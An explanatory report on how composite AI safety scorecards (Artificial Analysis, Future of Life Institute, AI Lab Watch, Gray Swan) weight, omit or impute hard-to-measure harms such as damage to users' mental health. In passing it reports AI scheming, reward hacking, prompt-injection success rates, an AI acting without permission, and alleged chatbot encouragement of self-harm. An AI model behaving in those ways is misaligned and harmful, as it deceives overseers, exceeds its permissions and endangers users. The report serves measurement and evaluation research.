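# Composite AI safety scores and the treatment of hard-to-measure harms

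## What a composite safety score is and why some harms resist measurement

A composite safety score combines several measurements of an AI system, or of the company behind it, into one number or grade. These measurements, called components, might include how often a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon or how well it protects personal data. Statisticians have long built composite scores to compare countries on innovation, competitiveness or sustainable development, and a 2006 review listed more than 160 of them. AI scores use the same arithmetic, and they too have some components that are much easier to measure than others.

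In AI safety scores, the components that are hard to measure are mostly the harms themselves. A laboratory can send a model a thousand dangerous requests and report within a day what share it refuses, but no one has a similar way to count the people who became more depressed because they talked to it. A component is hard to measure when accurate, comparable figures don't exist for every system or company in the ranking. Whoever builds the score can leave such a component out, score something measurable in its place, ask experts to judge it, give it little weight, or enter it as a range.

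### The basic formula

The usual composite is a weighted average:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here S is the score, each x is a component and each w is the weight on that component. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Every component runs from 0 to 100, with higher meaning safer, so S does too. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a system with components of 90, 60 and 70 scores 45 + 18 + 14 = 77. Raising the first component by ten points would add five points to S, compared with two for the same increase in the last.

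*AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), uses a score of this form. The score is a weighted sum of outcome safety, security awareness and task usefulness. The weights sum to 1, and outcome safety has the largest. If a task provides no opportunity to judge one of the three, that measure's weight drops to zero and the score depends only on the other two.

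The formula only works if a higher number means safer for every component, and published figures often don't follow that rule. The Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages six tests of hazardous behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer. Anyone using it as a component here would first have to subtract it from 100.

### Building a score

The standard guide to building composite scores is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its ten steps begin with defining the concept, before anyone looks at data. The OECD says this definition should be based on "what is desirable to measure", not on which indicators are available. If "safe" includes not making a depressed user worse, that belongs in the definition even if no test for it exists. The handbook also warns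 that composite scores can lead to bad policy if their makers ignore whatever is difficult to measure.

The builder next chooses the score's components. When the desired data do not exist, the builder may use a proxy, which is something measurable that stands in for the real quantity. The OECD gives the example of counting employees who have access to a computer when nobody knows how many use one. It asks builders to check proxies against the real quantity as far as the data permit, and to be open about the compromise. The builder then has to deal with gaps, where a figure exists for some systems but not others. How to handle a gap depends largely on why the figure is missing.

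The components then have to go onto one scale. A common method, min-max scaling, gives the worst system 0 and the best 100 and places the others in proportion. Suppose the best chatbot in a privacy test leaks personal data in 2% of trials, the worst in 42%, and a third in 12%. The third chatbot scores (42 − 12) / (42 − 2) × 100 = 75. If the worst chatbot leaves the market and the next worst leaks in 22% of trials, the third chatbot's score drops to (22 − 12) / (22 − 2) × 100 = 50, though its behavior hasn't changed. The OECD warns about extreme values for this reason. Fixed end points avoid the problem but require someone to choose them.

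The builder then weights the components and combines them into a score. The OECD describes weights as value judgements whatever method produces them, and this applies to equal weights too. Finally, the builder tests robustness by recomputing the score with other defensible components, scaling and weights to see whether the ranking holds.

### What the components describe

Two AI scores can share this arithmetic and be about quite different things. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is a score of model behaviour. Testers send each model harmful requests along with harmless ones on the same subjects, and the score combines the share of harmful requests that the model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers. (Without the second part, a model that refused everything would come top.)

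The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scores companies on their safety practices. Experts give letter grades, which convert to numbers from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. The summer 2026 edition covered nine companies in six domains. A company can have admirable policies and a model that fails safety tests, or the reverse, so scores for company practice and scores for model tests are poor guides to each other.

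Neither kind is direct evidence of what happened to anybody. That evidence has to come from the people who use a system and from the society around them. User harm means damage to the person using the system, such as worse mental health, dependence or acting on bad advice. A downstream effect is a consequence beyond the conversation or task, for other people, institutions or society. For example, if pupils learn less because software writes their essays, the effect shows up in their school and perhaps years later.

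An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University distinguishes a hazard, which is a possibility of future harm, from a harm, which is a negative impact that has occurred. It argues that harms come from whole systems in use, including the people and institutions involved, so reducing the hazard in one part does not necessarily reduce the harm. In one of its examples, developers train chatbots and add filters to block forbidden replies, but users then hold very long conversations in which the safety training becomes less effective, a problem that a test made of single questions would miss.

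In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) trace the steps from measure to harm. A measure captures some attribute of a system, an attribute outside its safe limits is a hazard, and a hazard may lead to harm. In lending, the attribute might be how a system's decisions are distributed across groups, the hazard a skewed distribution, and the harm an applicant being denied a loan. They collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers that claimed to assess whether AI systems live up to ethical principles. Of these measures, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its output, and 25.4% the interaction between user and output, with some counted in more than one category. The papers date mostly from 2017 to 2023, so the proportions may have changed since, but researchers had clearly focused on the model and its output, which are further from the harm than the user's interaction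 with the system.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) explains that tests on a provider's own data can help estimate how likely a harm is, but that estimating its severity requires evidence about effects outside the company.

### Why that evidence is hard to get

Some harms are hard to measure partly because researchers define them differently. Journalists and some psychiatrists use the term "AI psychosis", but the review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that this is not a formal clinical diagnosis, and *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* uses it only as a descriptive label. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) prefer "AI-associated delusions", by which they mean persistent false beliefs that take shape through sustained interaction with an AI. They distinguish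 these from general emotional harm and from misplaced trust in a chatbot. Two researchers using different definitions could therefore count different numbers of cases in the same patient files.

Experts disagree about single replies too. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated a model's answers to people in distress as desirable or undesirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had picked ratings at random. Artificial Analysis left bias and manipulation out of the first version of its index because the correct response is a matter of judgement.

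Even with a shared definition, it would be hard to establish cause. Pierre and colleagues published the first clinical case of new-onset psychosis associated with AI. According to a summary by Augustin and colleagues, the patient relapsed after stopping antipsychotic medication and then returning to the chatbot. Either change might explain the relapse, and a single case can't separate their effects. Studying more people would not necessarily solve the problem, because people who are already unwell may use chatbots more often. Heavy use and illness would then be correlated even if chatbots had no effect.

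The same dispute is before the courts. The Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that Matt and Maria Raine allege ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son to take his own life. OpenAI denies this and attributes the harm to his misuse of the product. In October 2026, eight US states filed suits over harm to young users, adding to dozens by private plaintiffs, but no court has established the states' allegations, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). A score based on the number of lawsuits against a company would measure accusations, whether or not they had been proven.

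Delay also makes some harms hard to measure. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, reportedly died on 12 February 2026. In October her parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn up a plan to take her off her medication over roughly 25 days. The allegations are unproven. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI had withdrawn the model, GPT-4o, from its consumer app on 13 February. Even if the allegations are true, a scorecard of the models on offer when the parents sued, about eight months later, would have described GPT-4o's successors. Warning signs can also build up slowly while someone uses a single model. OpenAI regards recognising such risk as a difficult, long-term problem, since the signals may be scattered across many ordinary messages.

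Rarity also makes some harms hard to measure. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, the first group comes to over half a million people. Yet a random sample of 1,000 users would contain 0.7 of them on average, and about half of such samples would contain none.

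Software that scans everyone's conversations for rare harms can flag far more false cases than real ones. Suppose 70 of 100,000 users show the signs, and a detector catches 90% of real cases but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 63 of the 70, along with 999 other people. Raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1% would add another 100 people, more than all the real cases combined. OpenAI accordingly cautions that small differences in method can change its figures significantly. It also tests its models on conversations chosen for their difficulty, which gives it more failures to study, but the error rates from those tests do not represent ordinary use. Averaging adds to the problem when the rare event is grave. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore excludes safety from its overall reliability score, because an agent might behave well 99% of the time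 and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

Companies hold much of the existing evidence. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its legal powers to order seven firms, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the negative effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. A later FTC investigation, covered in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, was also to begin with formal demands for information. Makers of scorecards have no such powers and depend on what companies choose to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists the use and impact of models after release among the subjects on which companies are most opaque.

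Published figures aren't always comparable either. OpenAI reports shares of weekly active users, in categories that it defined itself and expects to revise. The closest equivalent for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, is a study by Sharma and colleagues, who examined 1.5 million conversations for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A person who talks to a chatbot forty times in a week counts once in a per-user statistic and forty times in a per-conversation one. The categories also differ, so nobody could use the two results to work out which chatbot does its users more harm.

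### Systems A and B

Two hypothetical chatbots, System A and System B, illustrate how a hard-to-measure harm affects a composite score. Both have exact results on three components: refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards) and privacy. For the fourth component, protection from user harm, the evidence supports only a range.

| Component (0 to 100, higher is safer) | System A | System B |
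|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 90 | 80 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 80 | 75 |
| Privacy | 85 | 70 |
| Protection from user harm | between 20 and 80 | between 50 and 90 |

Each range in the last row means only that the true value lies somewhere within it. For System A, 25 is as consistent with the evidence as 50 or 75. To calculate a total for either system, someone has to choose four weights and decide what to enter in that row.

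## How current AI safety scores treat hard-to-measure harms

Anyone who publishes a scorecard has to decide how to handle the row left open in the table for Systems A and B. Artificial Analysis postponed the harms that are hardest to measure to a later version of its score. The Future of Life Institute asks experts to weigh them along with everything else. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gives less weight to whatever is hard to judge from public evidence. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes a separate result for each risk. All four work from tests, public documents or reported incidents.

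### Leaving the difficult harms for later

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The score draws on five evaluations. Four are the company's versions of the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company wrote the fifth to check whether models still refuse when someone uses common jailbreaking techniques.

Public tests give an idea of what a composite safety score can include. In FORTRESS, from the data company Scale AI, a panel of language models grades each reply against criteria written for that request. One resulting figure measures how readily a model produces potentially harmful content, and another measures how often it refuses harmless requests. OR-Bench has one set of harmless prompts that look sensitive, which a model should answer, and another set of toxic prompts, which it should refuse. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*,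 the demonstration version uses a program that searches each reply for typical refusal phrases and marks it 1 or 0.

Artificial Analysis combines the refusal and answer rates in what it calls a refusal-weighted mean. If, hypothetically, refusals carried two thirds of the weight, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score (2 × 95 + 70) / 3 = 86.7, while a model with the two figures reversed would score 78.3. With equal weights, both would score 82.5. Artificial Analysis justifies the extra weight by the nature of the harms it covers. This is easy to accept for requests for help with a chemical weapon, but it would be harder to defend for someone in distress, who may be no better off after a bare refusal.

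The company chose those harms from a taxonomy it drew up with Nvidia, Microsoft and other partners. The taxonomy gives 15 examples of risks across five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. The first version of the index includes four of them: offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and weapons such as chemical or biological ones. It leaves for later versions everything under data protection, bias and human-AI interaction, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (manipulative techniques that steer users into choices).

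Artificial Analysis says it began with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It put off bias and manipulation because they are matters of judgement, and privacy because it depends heavily on context. A sentence about someone's medical history, for example, might be a leak in one conversation and a necessary answer in another. The company calls the first version a starting point and plans to add these areas later.

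These are reasonable grounds for postponing a component, but without it the index covers much less than its name suggests. The index's partners, mostly technology companies, also influenced the choice by identifying the harms that concerned them most. A group of parents or psychiatrists might have ranked sycophancy near the top.

Artificial Analysis narrows the subject further by designing its test conditions to imitate a motivated actor. It tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, and runs models with downloadable weights on its own machines without a separate safety filter. This is a sensible way to study misuse, but the people chatbots harm are often ordinary users with no bad intentions, who may never make a request that a model should refuse. Even the self-harm component measures refusal of harmful requests, so a model could score very well on it and still make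 a lonely user more dependent over months of friendly conversation.

Some score makers exclude harm to users by definition. Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform in China that covers models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* lists the four kinds of risk it tracks: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The platform omits mental health because it covers only catastrophic risks, so a better measure of mental health wouldn't change what it includes. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, leaves out harms that its own taxonomy includes in the concept being measured.

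### Crediting only what leaves a public trace

A scorecard's rule about evidence can also leave things out case by case. *Measuring What Matters: The AI Pluralism Index* (Mushkani, 2026) grades AI producers on how far the people affected by their systems can influence objectives, data practices, safeguards and deployment. The index doesn't measure risk directly, and Mushkani recommends using it alongside safety evaluations. It is relevant here because it is unusually explicit about how it treats things that nobody outside a company can see.

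The index has four equally weighted parts: participation, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. A practice earns credit only if it leaves a public record that others can audit. For full credit, the record has to show who decides, how the process works and what came of it. A consultation that collects comments but never responds to them earns nothing. Private assurances to the project team and documents behind a paywall or login also earn nothing, because affected people can't inspect them.

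Mushkani then calculates three versions of each score. One counts every unknown indicator as 0, one skips the unknowns and averages the rest, and one counts every unknown as 1. Take a part of the index with ten indicators, of which four are known and average 0.5. The three versions are:

- 0.20 with unknowns as 0, since 4 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.20;
- 0.50 with unknowns skipped;
- 0.80 with unknowns as 1, since (4 × 0.5 + 6) / 10 = 0.80.

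Each score is reported with its coverage, the share of indicators for which evidence exists. In the pilot results, which skipped indicators without evidence, OpenAI came first with a score of 0.32 and coverage of about 40%, while Anthropic scored 0.20 with coverage of about 28%. Median coverage across the providers was only about 18%. Assuming for simplicity that each company's coverage was the same in all four parts, OpenAI's score could lie anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from about 0.06 to 0.78. The missing evidence could easily eliminate OpenAI's lead.

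For procurement and safety-critical uses, Mushkani recommends the version of the index that counts unknowns as 0. This puts the burden of proof on the company, but it gives no credit for good practices that the company doesn't disclose. He also warns that a company could game the index by publishing documents that don't correspond to any real practice.

Under the rule, a company loses no points for disclosing an incident, and if it publishes an analysis of what went wrong, the analysis counts as evidence of accountability. This avoids punishing candour, but it also makes the score a poor measure of how much harm the company's products have done.

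### The Future of Life Institute's mixture of tests, incidents and judgement

The Future of Life Institute counts incidents against the companies it grades. Its Summer 2026 index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies.

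Harm to users belongs mainly in the Current Harms domain, which has nine indicators.

| Indicator | What it covers | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Robustness, fairness and resistance to harmful behaviour | Model test |
| HELM AIR | Behaviour judged against emerging regulations and company policies | Model test |
| TrustLLM | Safety, ethics and agreement with human values | Model test |
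| Center for AI Safety benchmarks | Resistance to misuse, suitable refusals, calibration, honesty under pressure and ethical restraint | Model test |
| Protecting safeguards from fine-tuning | Whether further training can disable a model's safety features | Safeguard |
| Watermarking | Whether AI output carries a detectable mark | Safeguard |
| User privacy | Protection of user data from extraction, exposure or misuse | Safeguard |
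| Major safety incidents and response (new in 2026) | Publicly reported incidents and how the company handled them | Record of events |
| Military use of AI (new in 2026) | Military work and the policies that govern it | Record of conduct |

Before 2026, the domain had no indicator specifically for harm that had already happened to someone. The institute describes the domain as covering demonstrated outcomes rather than commitments or processes, but the seven older indicators are all tests or safeguards. A watermark is a precaution, and a benchmark result is an outcome only in the sense that it records how a model performed on a test.

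The model tests also cover a limited range of harms. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) introduced a collection of five benchmarks that together cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception, but not worsened mental health or emotional dependence.

Each expert grades only the domains that match their expertise, looking at all the evidence in a domain and giving every company one letter grade. The institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators, so one reviewer might judge mainly by benchmarks and another mainly by incidents. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight, so a domain with four indicators counts as much as one with ten. If a company's Current Harms grade rises from C (2.0) to B (3.0), its overall score rises by about 0.17. For comparison, Anthropic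 came first with 2.66, OpenAI had 2.28 and Mistral came last with 0.33.

Experts who set the weights themselves can consider harms that have no numerical measure, and their comments suggest that they did. Reviewers regarded good benchmark results as evidence of little more than basic functionality, and documented harms lowered the grades of companies that had done well on the tests. They criticised xAI, which received an F in the domain, over reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of minors. They also mentioned the lawsuits involving OpenAI and Google over suicides and self-harm. They credited Alibaba Cloud with properly handling an incident in which its AI had acted without permission.

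The same freedom makes the grades less consistent. The military indicator applied to all nine companies, and the Future of Life Institute found that xAI and Mistral were actively pursuing defence partnerships. Yet the institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. Anthropic still had the best Current Harms grade, a B-, but reviewers may have marked it down for conduct they didn't penalise at other companies. Readers can't check this because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A final C might come from reviewers who all chose C, or from an even split between B and D.

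The incident record is also distorted, because it includes alleged harms as well as established ones and depends on public reports. A company with hundreds of millions of users will probably appear in more reports than a company with one million, even if its product is no more dangerous to each user. Still, the incident record is the only one of the nine indicators that could reflect a death after a long conversation with a chatbot, however well the model did on benchmarks.

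The institute acknowledges that the domain leaves out AI-associated psychosis and self-harm, wrongful deaths, loss of users' cognitive independence, effects on education, concentration of power and environmental costs. It explains that many of these are hard to quantify, attribute or compare consistently across companies. It concludes that the domain "likely understates the true scope of harm" and intends to cover more of these harms in future editions. Some can already appear in the incident record, for example when a suicide leads to a lawsuit. Effects on education mostly don't appear there, because when pupils gradually learn less, there is usually no single event for a journalist to report.

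The institute also advises readers to treat benchmark performance as "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture". This makes most sense if the floor refers to the amount of harm, since benchmarks reveal some harm and real use adds more. A company's true grade would then be no better than its published one, although this isn't guaranteed, because a benchmark failure may never hurt anybody and reviewers had already marked some companies down for incidents. The advice also doesn't help readers judge the ranking. If all nine grades are too generous, the order could still be right, but it could be badly wrong if one company's products cause far more unmeasured harm than another's.

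The Future of Life Institute made a similar compromise elsewhere in the index. Companies rarely disclose how much they invest in protecting their models from theft, so the institute instead looks at how they assess cybersecurity risks from their models. It chose indicators partly based on whether it could find meaningful differences between companies. It acknowledges that this approach may undervalue things like safety culture, which can matter a great deal but produce few documents.

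### Weighting by quality of evidence

AI Lab Watch is a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices and is mainly worried about existential catastrophe. He rebuilt it in May 2025 and, according to the Future of Life Institute, last updated it on 15 September 2025. Its company ratings are therefore out of date, but its weighting method is still of interest.

AI Lab Watch (2025) scored seven companies in seven categories. These were the weights and the three best companies' results in July 2025:

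| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
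| Weighted score | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% |

An AI is "scheming" if it pretends to share its developers' aims while working against their safety measures. The total is the weighted average from the previous section. For Anthropic, risk assessment contributes 0.27 × 44 = 11.9 points and safety research contributes 0.14 × 68 = 9.5, which together make up most of its total of 27 points.

Unusually, Stein-Perlman based the weights on both how important each category currently is for safety and how much its criteria tell us about what a company is really doing. If two categories are equally important, but public documents show clearly how companies differ in the first and reveal almost nothing about the second, the second gets less weight. This keeps noise out of the total, but it also makes the total less sensitive to something that matters just as much. The main table shows only one weight per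 category, so a reader can't tell from it whether planning has 6% because Stein-Perlman thinks it less important or because the evidence about it is poor.

Scorecard makers have handled the lack of information about security in different ways. The Future of Life Institute decided that it couldn't assess how well companies protect their models and used a related question instead. AI Lab Watch kept the category, gave it 12% of the total and scored it from public information. No company got more than 5%. The low scores might mean that the companies were badly prepared, or that they were prepared but kept their security measures private, which would often be sensible.

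Stein-Perlman says on the site that the criteria aren't exhaustive, that some important variables are hard to measure, and that the scores and weights are largely judgement calls. He added in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) that he saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information and didn't feel great about the numbers. When a commenter asked why he still included so many, he replied that the numbers contained a lot of real information that more cautious designs would fail to convey. This seems right for large gaps, such as Anthropic's 27% against Meta's 5%, but it is much less convincing for the six-point gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which a few different judgement calls could remove.

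None of the seven categories covers users' mental health or AI's effects on schools. As with Concordia AI's platform, the omission follows from the choice of subject, and even a precise measurement of either would have no obvious place in the table.

### Reporting each risk separately

The remaining option is not to calculate a total. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched in early December 2026, presents results separately for each of its 17 benchmarks and has 78 reports on individual models. Gray Swan writes the benchmarks itself and keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

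The tracker sorts risks into nine areas. Four are catastrophic: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The other five are security, data protection, harmful content, human-AI interaction and bias. This list is almost the same as the one in the taxonomy that Artificial Analysis published with Gray Swan and other partners. But Gray Swan already publishes figures for behaviours that Artificial Analysis postponed. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for example, has a rate of 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns. Whether a reply is manipulative may be a matter of judgement, as Artificial Analysis believes, but a testing company can make that judgement, apply it to every model and publish the result under its own name. Readers who disagree can then ignore that one figure.

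Separate figures also show differences that an average would hide. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in the test for reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, cheating in 0.8% of runs. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads, the best two were Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. Attackers succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. A company choosing a model to read incoming email would care mostly about prompt injection, and might well choose the wrong one if it relied on a single safety ranking.

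Gray Swan's results would be awkward to average because they measure different things. The chemical misuse figure is the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards, the reward hacking figure is the share of runs with cheating, and the prompt injection figure is measured over 15 attacks, so a 5% rate means something different in each case. Gray Swan also has chemical misuse results for 54 models but reward hacking results for only 20, and its report on GPT-6.2 Astra contains 16 results while its report on Gemini 4 Neon contains eight. Averaging the available results would therefore compare models on different sets of tests.

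Separate reporting leaves readers to weigh the risks, though they may have less time and knowledge to do so than the testers. It also doesn't account for harms that have no benchmark. The sycophancy test measures how a model behaves in set tasks, but the tracker has no column for how many people have lost touch with reality after months of flattery.

### How much evaluation there is to draw on

Scorecard makers can only combine existing evaluations, and few of those cover social effects. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that nearly all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, while responsible AI benchmarking is increasing but not keeping up with the technology and its deployment. Publishing more benchmarks doesn't necessarily help. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a review that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 were being used to evaluate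 state-of-the-art models in March 2024.

The most detailed count comes from Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. Between July and October 2025 they collected 186 reports that developers had issued when releasing a model. They also collected 248 sources from after release, including studies and public leaderboards. Of these, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers, while in the other 20 a developer reported on its own models and on those of others. The researchers then scored the reporting on seven subjects:

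- bias and stereotypes;
- sensitive content, such as hate speech;
- unequal performance for different groups;
- environmental costs;
- privacy;
- financial costs;
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

The researchers found that developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and that it was declining for bias and environmental impact. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But only the developer can report with authority on where its data came from, what its infrastructure costs or how its content moderators work. In interviews, developers said such disclosures had low priority unless they helped people adopt the product or a rule required them. A scorecard that relied on developers' reports would therefore tend to lack the same components for many companies.

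The choice of sources affects these findings somewhat. Reuel and colleagues accepted third-party papers only if they were peer-reviewed, which favours academic topics and excludes most journalism. They left out evaluations by bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, because those evaluations focus on subjects like biological weapons. Some of the researchers had worked on models or evaluations in the sample, though the team applied the same procedure to everything in it.

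The more important limit is that they chose to study only the properties of models, and not the effects of models on people and society. Their seven subjects come from a taxonomy that separates the two. Developers control a model's properties and can often assess them without knowing how anyone will use the model, so the reported gaps are all in the easier part of the work. The study's scope included measuring stereotypes in a model's output, but not finding out whether those stereotypes lead to discrimination, or how models affect trust, inequality or the concentration of authority.

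## What leaving out a component does to the score

The easiest way to handle the empty row in the table for Systems A and B is to delete it and average the other three components. System A then scores (90 + 80 + 85) / 3 = 85, and System B scores (80 + 75 + 70) / 3 = 75. Deleting the row gives the same totals as entering 85 for A's protection from user harm and 75 for B's, even though nobody seems to have assumed anything about user harm. For System A, for example, (90 + 80 + 85 + 85) / 4 is also 85.

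Filling in a missing value with an estimate is called imputation. In *Step 3 (Part II): Missing data*, a set of training slides for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Domínguez-Torreiro (2019) uses the term "shadow imputation" for skipping the missing value and averaging the rest. According to the slides, this is the default among people who build composite scores, and it is a way of treating the data even if nobody notices it.

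Leaving out protection from user harm implicitly gives System A a score of 85 for it, which is implausible because the evidence supports a range of 20 to 80. System B's hidden estimate of 75 is within its range of 50 to 90, but the evidence gives no reason to prefer 75 to 60 or 85.

### The size of the error

Let R be the weighted average of the measured components, m the true value of the missing one and w its weight. The full score would be (1 − w)R + wm, and the score without the missing component is R. The difference is:

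R − [(1 − w)R + wm] = w(R − m)

Leaving out a component therefore changes the score by that component's weight times the gap between the average of the other components and the missing component's true value. With four equal weights, A's score of 85 is too high by 0.25 × (85 − 80) = 1.25 points if the missing value is 80, and by 16.25 points if it is 20. B's score could be 6.25 points too high or 3.75 points too low. The score is too high for a system that does worse on the missing component than on the others, and too low for one that does better.

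Leaving out a component gives it a weight of zero, which makes the error zero too but changes the definition of safety. Whoever leaves it out should defend the new definition.

The ranking can also change. A leads B by 10 points on the measured components, which make up three quarters of the full score, so this lead adds 7.5 points to A's advantage. User harm makes up the other quarter, so B overtakes A if it scores more than 30 points higher on that component. If the true values for user harm were 40 for A and 75 for B, for example, A's full score would be 73.75 and B's would be 75. These values are within the ranges, but so are 80 for A and 50 for B, which would increase A's lead to 15 points.

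### Missing for everyone or only for some

If no system has a figure for user harm, all the scores still depend on the same three tests, so readers can fairly compare A and B on refusals, jailbreaks and privacy. They can't treat the result as a comparison of safety in the sense the builder first had in mind. The builder can largely fix this by giving the score a narrower name and stating next to it what is missing.

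Renaming the score doesn't help if the user harm result is missing for only some systems. Suppose System C has the same results as A on the three measured components, and its developer also publishes a user harm result of 60. C scores 0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × 60 = 78.75. If A's true value is also 60 but its developer publishes nothing, A scores 85. The two systems are equally safe, but C scores 6.25 points lower because its developer published a mediocre result. The version of Mushkani's AI Pluralism Index that skips unknown indicators has this problem.

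### Why a figure is missing

How badly this distorts a comparison depends on why the figures are missing. Statisticians distinguish three patterns:

- **Missing completely at random.** The absence has nothing to do with any of the values, as when a server failure wipes out the results of a few arbitrary models. The remaining results are a fair sample.
- **Missing at random.** The absence depends only on things the builder can see. Small companies might run fewer user studies, for instance, but if those without a study are no worse than other companies of the same size, the builder can use size to estimate what is missing.
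- **Not missing at random.** The absence depends on the missing value itself. Domínguez-Torreiro gives the example of people whose income affects whether they report it. A company that studies its users and publishes only good results would also fit.

The third pattern can distort scores a lot. If six companies have true user-harm scores of 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and those below 60 don't publish theirs, the published scores average 70 and the unpublished ones average 40. A builder who fills the gaps with the published average gives each non-publishing company 30 points too many on average, which adds an average of 7.5 points to its total if user harm has a weight of 0.25.

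Withheld safety data often fits this pattern because a company usually knows its result before deciding whether to publish it. It also has little reason to volunteer a bad one, since developers interviewed by Reuel and colleagues gave low priority to disclosures that don't help adoption. But a missing result doesn't prove that the result was bad. A study may have been too expensive, or the company may never have tried to measure the harm.

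Domínguez-Torreiro notes that there is no accurate way to test whether data are missing at random, but adds that methods designed for that case still work fairly well when they aren't. This is plausible if the other components predict the missing one, but much less so if a company hides a result because it was unexpectedly bad.

The Joint Research Centre slides also give rules of thumb for how much can be missing:

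- Imputation is often unreliable if more than 40% of all values are missing.
- At least half of the systems should have a valid figure for a component. Otherwise the builder should drop the component and consider an alternative.
- Each system should have at least 65% to 75% of the components within each part of the score. Otherwise the builder should leave that system out of the calculation.

The 2019 Global Innovation Index ranked a country only if it had data for at least two thirds of the indicators in each half of the index. Coverage in the AI Pluralism Index pilot was far lower.

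Few companies have a usable figure for user harm, so applying the rule about components literally would remove that component from most AI scores. The rule is about whether a builder can trust the estimates, not how much the harm matters. A builder who leaves out user harm for lack of data should therefore state that the score is incomplete.

### Ways to fill the gap

If other systems do have results for user harm, the builder can use them to estimate A's. Suppose four other systems score 72, 56, 52 and 40 on user harm, and that their averages on the other three components are 90, 80, 70 and 60 respectively. The usual repairs give A quite different totals:

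| Repair | Value entered for A's user harm | A's total |
|---|---|---|
| Average of A's other components (omission) | 85 | 85 |
| Average of the other systems | 55 | 77.5 |
| Average of the two most similar systems | 64 | 79.75 |
| Regression | 65 | 80 |
| Multiple imputation, five draws | 50, 60, 65, 70, 80 | 76.25 to 83.75, average 80 |
| Lowest value of any system | 40 | 73.75 |

Filling the gap with the other systems' average score at least uses data from the right component, but it ignores everything known about system A. It also makes systems look more alike than they are, because every system missing that score gets the same value.

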